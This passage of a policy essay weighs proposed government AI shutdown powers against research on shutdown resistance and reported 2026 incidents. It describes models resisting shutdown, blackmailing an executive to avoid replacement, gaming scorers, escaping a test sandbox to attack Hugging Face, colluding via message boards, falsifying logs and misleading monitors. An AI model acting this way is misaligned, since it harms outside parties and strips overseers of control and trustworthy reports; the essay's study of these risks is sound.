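This is a slight problem for a power held by ministers, who would usually know less about a system than its developer. A robot following this logic would have less reason to accept an order from someone more likely to be wrong. But developers don't program today's leading models to make this calculation, so the game is better evidence of what a good design could achieve than of how existing systems behave.

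Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised a more basic problem, which is that the robot's designers may have made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. Carey's example assumes a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts a large loss as a large gain, and an even chance that a risky action would be harmful. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the robot takes the action and ignores an instruction to shut down, causing a loss of 50. Those cases subtract 2.5 from the average result. The human can gain at most 2 in any case, so they lose on average whatever instructions they give.

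Carey then tried some repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty version of the robot can find a route on which nobody can press the button, it takes that route and the human loses again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Setting the reward exactly equal to what the robot would have gained by continuing works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

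An off switch is needed when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being right. Carey argues for systems that obey as long as one small, verified component works. This gives some support to people who want a switch outside the machine, but a robot that avoids its own off button could try to avoid an outside switch too.

As Thorstad explains, Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) makes six assumptions about how an AI agent ranks outcomes and plans ahead. One is that the agent cares whether it has interfered with its shutdown button only because of what happens afterwards. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

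Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. They would still prefer better results to worse ones among runs of the same length. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way to collect coins on a small grid, with nearly ideal results by their own measures. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance, because an agent that could collect far more coins by running longer would still choose at random between a long run and a short one.

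Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the machine to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop on request, particularly since an urgent request is evidence that something has gone wrong. This is a good reply if developers can train a machine to care about such requests, but it is less reassuring in Carey's case, where they tried to and made a mistake.

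Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. They show that in some situations it never met in training, most of those goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that real models apply what they have learned to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. That seems right for ordinary cases, but there are few past examples of a machine facing a real shutdown with much at stake.

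The first premise is only that a capable system may resist, and the theory gives good reason to think so. The experiments are more useful for estimating how likely resistance is, which the theory can't do.

### From the premises to the power

Someone can accept the first premise and reject the conclusion, as the British government more or less does. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the safeguards he proposed, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". His government had rejected the kill switch less than three months earlier. The two positions are compatible if ministers think international standards and testing would do more good, but Burnham still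 needs to explain who would step in and how.

The third premise combines three problems that call for different laws. A company may have no working off switch, in which case Parliament or Congress could require it to build one without giving any official the power to use it. A company may have a switch but refuse to use it, and then a developer order would help. Or the system may be running somewhere the company can't reach, and then only an infrastructure order has much chance of working. Lieu and Moran cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, those voters supported making companies build the switch, which goes much less far than letting a minister close a data centre.

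The British supporters also describe a power that could be used earlier than the one they drafted. Sobel told MPs that ministers could order a shutdown where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". But NC12, as published by UK Parliament, requires a relevant system to have been compromised already. Clement-Jones's promise to halt a system before it compromises national infrastructure also conflicts with this requirement, unless he means stopping a first intrusion from spreading.

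Even if all five premises are true, they show only that a shutdown power could be useful in some emergency. Supporters also need to show that milder measures would not work as well, that the benefits would outweigh the harm from mistaken shutdowns, and that a government would not abuse the power. A catastrophe may be bad enough to justify precautions on weak evidence, as some would argue, but closing a data centre by mistake could also do serious harm, so precaution alone doesn't settle the matter.

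### Could a system that evades its developer evade the state?

The first and fourth premises are in tension. If a system is clever enough to escape the company that built it, despite the company's engineers and detailed records, it is unclear why a government department could stop it. Sobel comes close to conceding this in the PoliticsHome article, where he backs the kill switch but admits that it has limits. He predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and make copies, and writes that "nobody will control it" once it exists.

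The best reply is that the power is for systems of middling capability, which can escape their developer's control but which the state can still shut down. Lieu's case for the bill fits this reply because it rests on closed-weight models that are "already doing" unauthorised hacks. The Brown University paper on cutting off an AI system's electricity also considers such a system.

There could well be AI systems that a state could shut down but their developer could not, because the state's advantage comes more from its legal powers than from technical skill. If an agent copied itself onto servers rented from a cloud company, its developer could ask the company to disconnect them, but a government could compel it to, along with the network and electricity companies. The agent would not need to be superintelligent to escape its developer, and it might have no defence against the government's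 orders.

It is much harder to say how often this would happen. The system must be dangerous enough to justify an emergency order, outside its developer's control, and still running where officials can find it. The state's legal advantage also ends at the border. According to Slashdot, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that switching off access to a model in an emergency "will do little to protect you" if American companies go on to build superintelligence. Foreign developers are less of a problem for Lieu's bill because so many leading developers are American, but Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

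This reply also limits the benefits that supporters can claim for the power. If the power works only against middling systems, it might prevent smaller harms, such as the attacks on infrastructure that Clement-Jones describes, but not the greater harm that a superintelligence could do.

### The case that only a halt to development is enough

Other critics think the danger is real but an emergency power comes too late. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, calls it common sense to prevent the development of superintelligence outright. Its author had joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 others in calling for a prohibition until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

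Their argument is mainly about timing. Officials can use an emergency power only after they notice an emergency, and a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to hide what it is doing until shutdown would no longer work. Carey's robot does something similar when it takes the route without a button. If a superintelligence behaved like that, the shutdown order would come too late, so the only safe time to stop it would be before anyone built it.

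Several supporters of the kill switch agree with much of this. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed Lieu's bill as a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. Sobel has proposed both the emergency power and the ban, and cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, who has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

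The timing argument is strong if a system could go from harmless to unstoppable without much warning. It is weaker if capabilities grow gradually, because less capable systems would cause trouble first, and an emergency power could limit the damage and give governments some practice. A national ban, like a kill switch, also doesn't reach computing in other countries. Sobel accepts that the British bill may not bring about an international agreement by itself.

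A ban would also need enforcing, and an obvious way to do so is to close the data centre where a company is breaking it. In a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly, Miotti wrote that NC12 would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence on British soil. But ministers usually couldn't use NC12 in that case, because it requires an existing compromise. To enforce a ban, Parliament would need to let them act on evidence of the development itself.

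## Do AI systems resist being shut down?

In experiments, AI systems sometimes resist being shut down, although the leading models of 2026 do so much less often than those of 2025. The experiments measure how a model tends to act when it is ordered to stop and has some way of not complying. They don't show whether it would succeed against a company or government trying to stop it.

### Palisade's shutdown test

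Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the best-known test in 2025. They had thirteen leading models work through a list of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. As Thorstad reports, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The study covered more than 100,000 runs, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper arguing that safe AI should place no value on its own survival.

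Those rates are less surprising given that the models had been told to finish the problems but not to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to the user's message to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they made it clearer that the shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. Telling it that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2%.

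Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types anything. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs with the instruction there. This matters because a company would naturally put a permanent rule about obeying shutdowns in the system prompt.

Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that the other twelve models' results might count as evidence against widespread resistance. The o4-mini figure makes this look too generous to those models. It is harder to answer Thorstad's other objections, that Palisade studied only one task and that nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept going.

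### Were the instructions just unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, proposed that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, which were incompatible, without making it clear enough which took priority. When they read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting, they found that it often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

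Resistance to shutdown disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini when the instructions were rewritten to put the shutdown first and explain how to comply with it. It stayed at zero when the models were also told that they would be wiped and replaced by newer ones, which is when a survival drive should have been easiest to see.

A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated this comparison on o4-mini, with 100 runs under each set of instructions. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs under Palisade's instructions and in none under the clarified ones, though zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Neither follow-up tested Grok 4, which had still resisted in a small share of runs under Palisade's strongest instruction.

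Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They agreed that the behaviour came largely from a push to complete the task, but pointed out that their strongest instruction had not worked on every model. They also pointed out that researchers can nearly always find wording that removes a known behaviour, but that it is much harder to predict where the behaviour will turn up next.

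The two groups disagree less about what happened than about how worrying it is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents, which developers can reduce by giving clearer instructions. People who accept instrumental convergence reply that a model staying on because its task requires it is what the theory predicts, and that nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance. For a shutdown power, why an agent keeps running matters less than what would stop it. An agent that keeps attacking a hospital's network because someone told it to finish the job does as much damage as one that wants to survive, but a clear order is much more likely to stop the first.

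### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, put models under much more pressure. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email agent at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that same day. In the main version, the model also had an assigned goal, to serve American interests, which its replacement would not share. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better-performing model with the same priorities.

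| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflicting goal and a planned replacement | Blackmail rate with a planned replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

An unfinished task explains GPT-4.1's behaviour well, since the blackmail stopped when the goal was removed, but it doesn't explain Claude Opus 4's. Clear instructions also helped less than they had in Palisade's test. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 three prohibitions, including one against using anyone's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

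The researchers closed off the harmless options and repeatedly adjusted the scenario until two of Anthropic's own models misbehaved often, so these numbers are not forecasts. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in real use.

The following month, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory to test. Summerfield and colleagues urge researchers who study scheming to avoid all three mistakes.

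Anthropic's blackmail study included a control, so it withstands criticism better than the popular account, which centred on one menacing email. When there was no planned replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the sixteen models blackmailed anyone, so the pressure in the scenario did cause the behaviour. It is less clear why, but Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

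The warning about human traits still applies. In 2026, University of California researchers found models acting to preserve other models. They suggested that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026), or that the models were reproducing patterns from human writing, which seems more likely.

Later work at Anthropic supports that more mundane explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools. Faced with the fictional company, the models apparently treated the scenario as a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in their training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In another experiment, training a model on descriptions of Claude's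 intended character and stories about well-behaved AI cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is evidence against a survival instinct, but an agent acting out a story about a rogue AI can still do harm if it has access to real tools such as email.

### What newer models do

The 2025 rates no longer apply to current models. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on Anthropic's test, with no blackmail.

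A model that does well on a well-known test may still misbehave elsewhere, though. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Broader training worked better. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave cut its average failure rate on three related tests from 22% to 15%. Training it instead on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, cut the rate to about 1%.

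New tests are therefore more useful than repeats of old ones. The largest, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), took records of software agents partway through their work and inserted an order to stop. It tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the order at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check whether the order carried a trusted operator's digital signature. With that check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests in all three settings.

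Removing the signature check made a large difference. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. The last column covers runs in which the researchers hid a fake stop order in a file or query result the agent had to read, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
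| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An AI agent that obeys anyone's shutdown order is easy to sabotage, but one that is wary of fake orders will ignore some real ones. Fable 5 did badly without a way to check where the order came from and perfectly with one, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was caution about the order's source.

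The published percentages imply that in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, a model confirmed that the order to stop was genuine and still didn't stop, so caution doesn't explain every failure. The most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious on the command-line tasks, and that the task came first in the developers' sessions. Some failures were trivial. In nearly a fifth of those from the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Others look like overeagerness. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

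Obeying a plain order to stop is also a poor guide to how a model treats other limits. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, 20 times each, in the role of a research agent whose managers had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed the signed stop orders, interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. The other eleven models interfered covertly in only one of their 220 runs, but several often interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

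OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol met a barrier, such as a denied-access message, and looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally surround the model.

Clearly worded rules still help with the newer model. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

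### Models that recognise a test

All these results are less reliable if models can tell they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting in it. Across 500 runs, the model said it was in a test about 65% of the time and in a real deployment about 21% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are.

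Suspecting a test can also make a model resist more. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted Palisade's shutdown partly because the situation looked like a puzzle. But in the overruled-researcher scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it interfered covertly about as often in those runs as in the other eight. Test recognition probably hides some deliberate misconduct, such as blackmail, and exaggerates resistance in set-ups that resemble a game.

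Showing that a model misbehaves only when it treats a situation as unreal offers little reassurance, because the model may mistake a real situation for an unreal one. According to OpenAI's system card, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their instructions in earlier security incidents.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. Researchers can't fix this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reported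 of its Mythos 5 model.

The developers' sessions in *ShutdownMod* are the best attempt so far to avoid this problem. Two other AI models scored how much each transcript looked like a test, from 0 to 1. The sessions averaged 0.79 once they included the stop order, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. The two sets of standard tasks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The judges' scores are only a proxy for what the tested model detects, but the 1.4% failure rate from the developers' sessions is probably the most realistic figure available.

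### A deployed system and a real order

Under Lieu's bill, a shutdown order would go to the company, whose staff would not need the model's agreement to stop it. A model's tendency to resist matters when staff rely on agents to stop their own work in an orderly way, or when an agent has enough access to interfere before staff can stop it.

The evidence on orderly stopping is fairly reassuring for the leading American models, provided that the order is clear and the agent can verify it. But even a very low failure rate could leave many agents running in a large service. If a company had 100,000 agents running and 0.3% ignored the order, 300 would keep working, and staff would have to cut them off some other way. Biyani and colleagues blocked any further commands and recorded only the response to a single order, so their results don't show whether such agents would obey a second one.

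There is much less evidence on interference. An agent that persuaded its operator never to order a shutdown would get a perfect score in *ShutdownMod*. All the goals in those tests also came from the task at hand, whereas supporters of a shutdown power worry most about a system that acquired a harmful goal in training and pursues it across many tasks. Anthropic's replacement-only scenario comes closer to that case, but its published rates are for models from 2025 and earlier.

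The reassuring results also depend on an operator who has told the agent to accept shutdowns and given it a way to recognise a genuine order. The highest failure rate in *ShutdownMod* came from Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that anyone can run without taking either step. An agent started by a careless or hostile operator would be in much the same position as the models in Palisade's first condition, which had a task to finish and no instruction to allow shutdown.

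## Could an AI system escape its operators and keep running?

An agent that ignores an order to stop is still running on its operator's computers, where the operator can usually cut it off. To get away, it would have to leave the environment that confines it, obtain a copy of its own weights or some other computing to use, pay for that computing, stay unnoticed, and survive attempts to remove it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment, used other companies' machines and went unnoticed for days. Investigators did not report that any agent had set up a working copy of itself elsewhere.

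### Tests of self-replication

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided escape into similar steps in RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025. The tests covered obtaining money and computing, getting model weights out of a secured system, copying a model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. The models could rent cloud servers and copy lightly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

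Later models did better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said two leading models had success rates above 60% on its replication tests, although it thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

Scores on separate steps are hard to turn into a probability of escape. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Even at that rate, some agents could escape if a company ran thousands at once, though a failed attempt could alert the operator before the next one. The tests are even less informative about superintelligence, because a much more capable model might easily do a task that the tested model couldn't do with the tools its testers gave it. A high score also doesn't show that a model would try to escape.

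An agent might also do a lot of harm without leaving the company that runs it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risk of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, meaning agents that run within an AI company but are not under its control. Such an agent is already close to the model weights and computing, so it wouldn't need to rent a server or pass an identity check. It would need to work for long periods without help, which agents increasingly can. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks.

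### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, and had switched off many of the safeguards on its public models. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

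On 8 July, agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. They also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, traced about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

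The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI. They also obtained credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

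Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through monitoring that uses a language model to separate serious alerts from routine ones. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. They tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

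OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led its staff to start shutting down the tests. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found credentials matching those stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

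OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents knocked out the software service, staff took it offline and removed the agents' access. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

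OpenAI had the authority to end the tests but didn't understand what was happening. A government relying on OpenAI for information would have known even less. Lieu's bill might not have helped, because its reporting duty excludes structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains.

### Did the agents try to survive?

Almost everything the investigators found suggests that the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI identified a primary driver of their behavior as attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on attempts to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents discovered within hours how to produce the flags, but they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the days the agents spent attacking another company did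 not improve their scores.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while gathering information for the group. Agents with a strong drive to survive would presumably have protected their own runs.

This is only partly reassuring, because some agents abandoned their assigned tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the others. That is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, although self-preservation wasn't among the intermediate goals. One agent held back because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few read the messages and refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack sped up quickly joined in.

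The investigators' account of motives relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that, as they acknowledged, had taken part in the attack and might have misled them. They used it to analyse most of the material because they had six days at OpenAI and far more to read than three people could manage. They also couldn't question the main model, and they had agreed not to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their evidence that agents sacrificed their own runs seems fairly solid, since it includes what the agents did as well as the reasons they gave, but it covers only one kind of task over less than a week.

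### Other agents that exceeded their limits

AISI had an incident of its own a week after OpenAI's announcement. It was running a hacking exercise on seven models and had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of these, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour.

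The agents had not escaped any containment, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. AISI attributes their behaviour mainly to persistence on a difficult task, made worse in some runs by a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible. Some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, which is too many to dismiss as a fluke.

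Anthropic also looked through its own records and, at the end of July, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the model connected.

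In the worst of these cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its assessment to biased reasoning combined with recklessness. When it reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, even when it was more willing to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign in the four cases of goals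 beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. That finding doesn't cover AISI's tests, where an agent left instructions that later agents used, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents, some of which happened during more ordinary work. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

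Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it used a Philadelphia police tip form to say that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not prohibit using forms in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

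*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of the four kinds of behaviour it described involved a model copying itself or resisting shutdown. These behaviours are better evidence of how agents treat everyday restrictions than of any ability to escape.

### How far the agents got

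Only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. They exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about, which goes beyond passing a replication test in a prepared environment. The agents in the other cases got online because people had left the connection open, by choice or by mistake.

OpenAI's agents also used outside computing, running programs on Hugging Face's systems and in a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face described the software that directed the attack as "self-migrating", but it was the agents' tools that moved. The model presumably stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, since OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy its weights. Moving a leading model would be much harder than moving its tools, because it needs a lot of specialised hardware wherever it runs. The research cluster that agents took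 over on 19 July supported virtual machines, and control of it wouldn't necessarily have given them the weights. An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to steal the weights, since it could download a copy.

Payment was harder for the agents. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment companies and to find cryptocurrency. Anthropic reports that both attempts failed, and that the model then found a free email service that didn't require a number. The failures fit the weakness with identity checks that AISI found in 2025, but that weakness offers limited protection because an agent that can use stolen credentials or other people's machines may never need a bank account.

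The agents did surprisingly well at going unnoticed, mostly because nobody was watching closely.

| Case | How the agents reached the internet | Time before the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Broke out of an isolated environment | 11 days from the new message board to the alert |
| AISI's hacking exercise | AISI had switched access on | About three days |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | A mistake in the test set-up | About seven months in the oldest case |

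Some of OpenAI's agents also worked on ways to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of what they had done. About 7% succeeded in small trials, making the record show a different command from the one that had run. In their written reasoning, the agents always talked about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people, but a false record could mislead a human investigator just as well.

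Monitoring improved after the summer, but a model can also mislead an automated monitor without tampering with anything. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviewed models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

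Removing the agents took several attempts. They had a new message board within three days of losing the old one. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then shut down the whole family of research models and had locked away the weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version in use. There is no sign that the agents resisted this shutdown. The delay occurred because OpenAI had difficulty finding every running version of its model on its own computers, which is presumably easier than finding a stolen copy on someone else's.

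The agents' limitations may give a misleading picture of superintelligence. The agents overloaded the service they depended on, interfered with one another's work and discussed their plans in tens of thousands of messages. A system much better at avoiding attention would be less likely to appear in a list of incidents, so the lack of a known full escape is weaker evidence than it seems. But the incidents don't show that such a system exists, or that a more capable model would share these agents' faults. Most of the incidents happened in hacking tests with normal safeguards removed. OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

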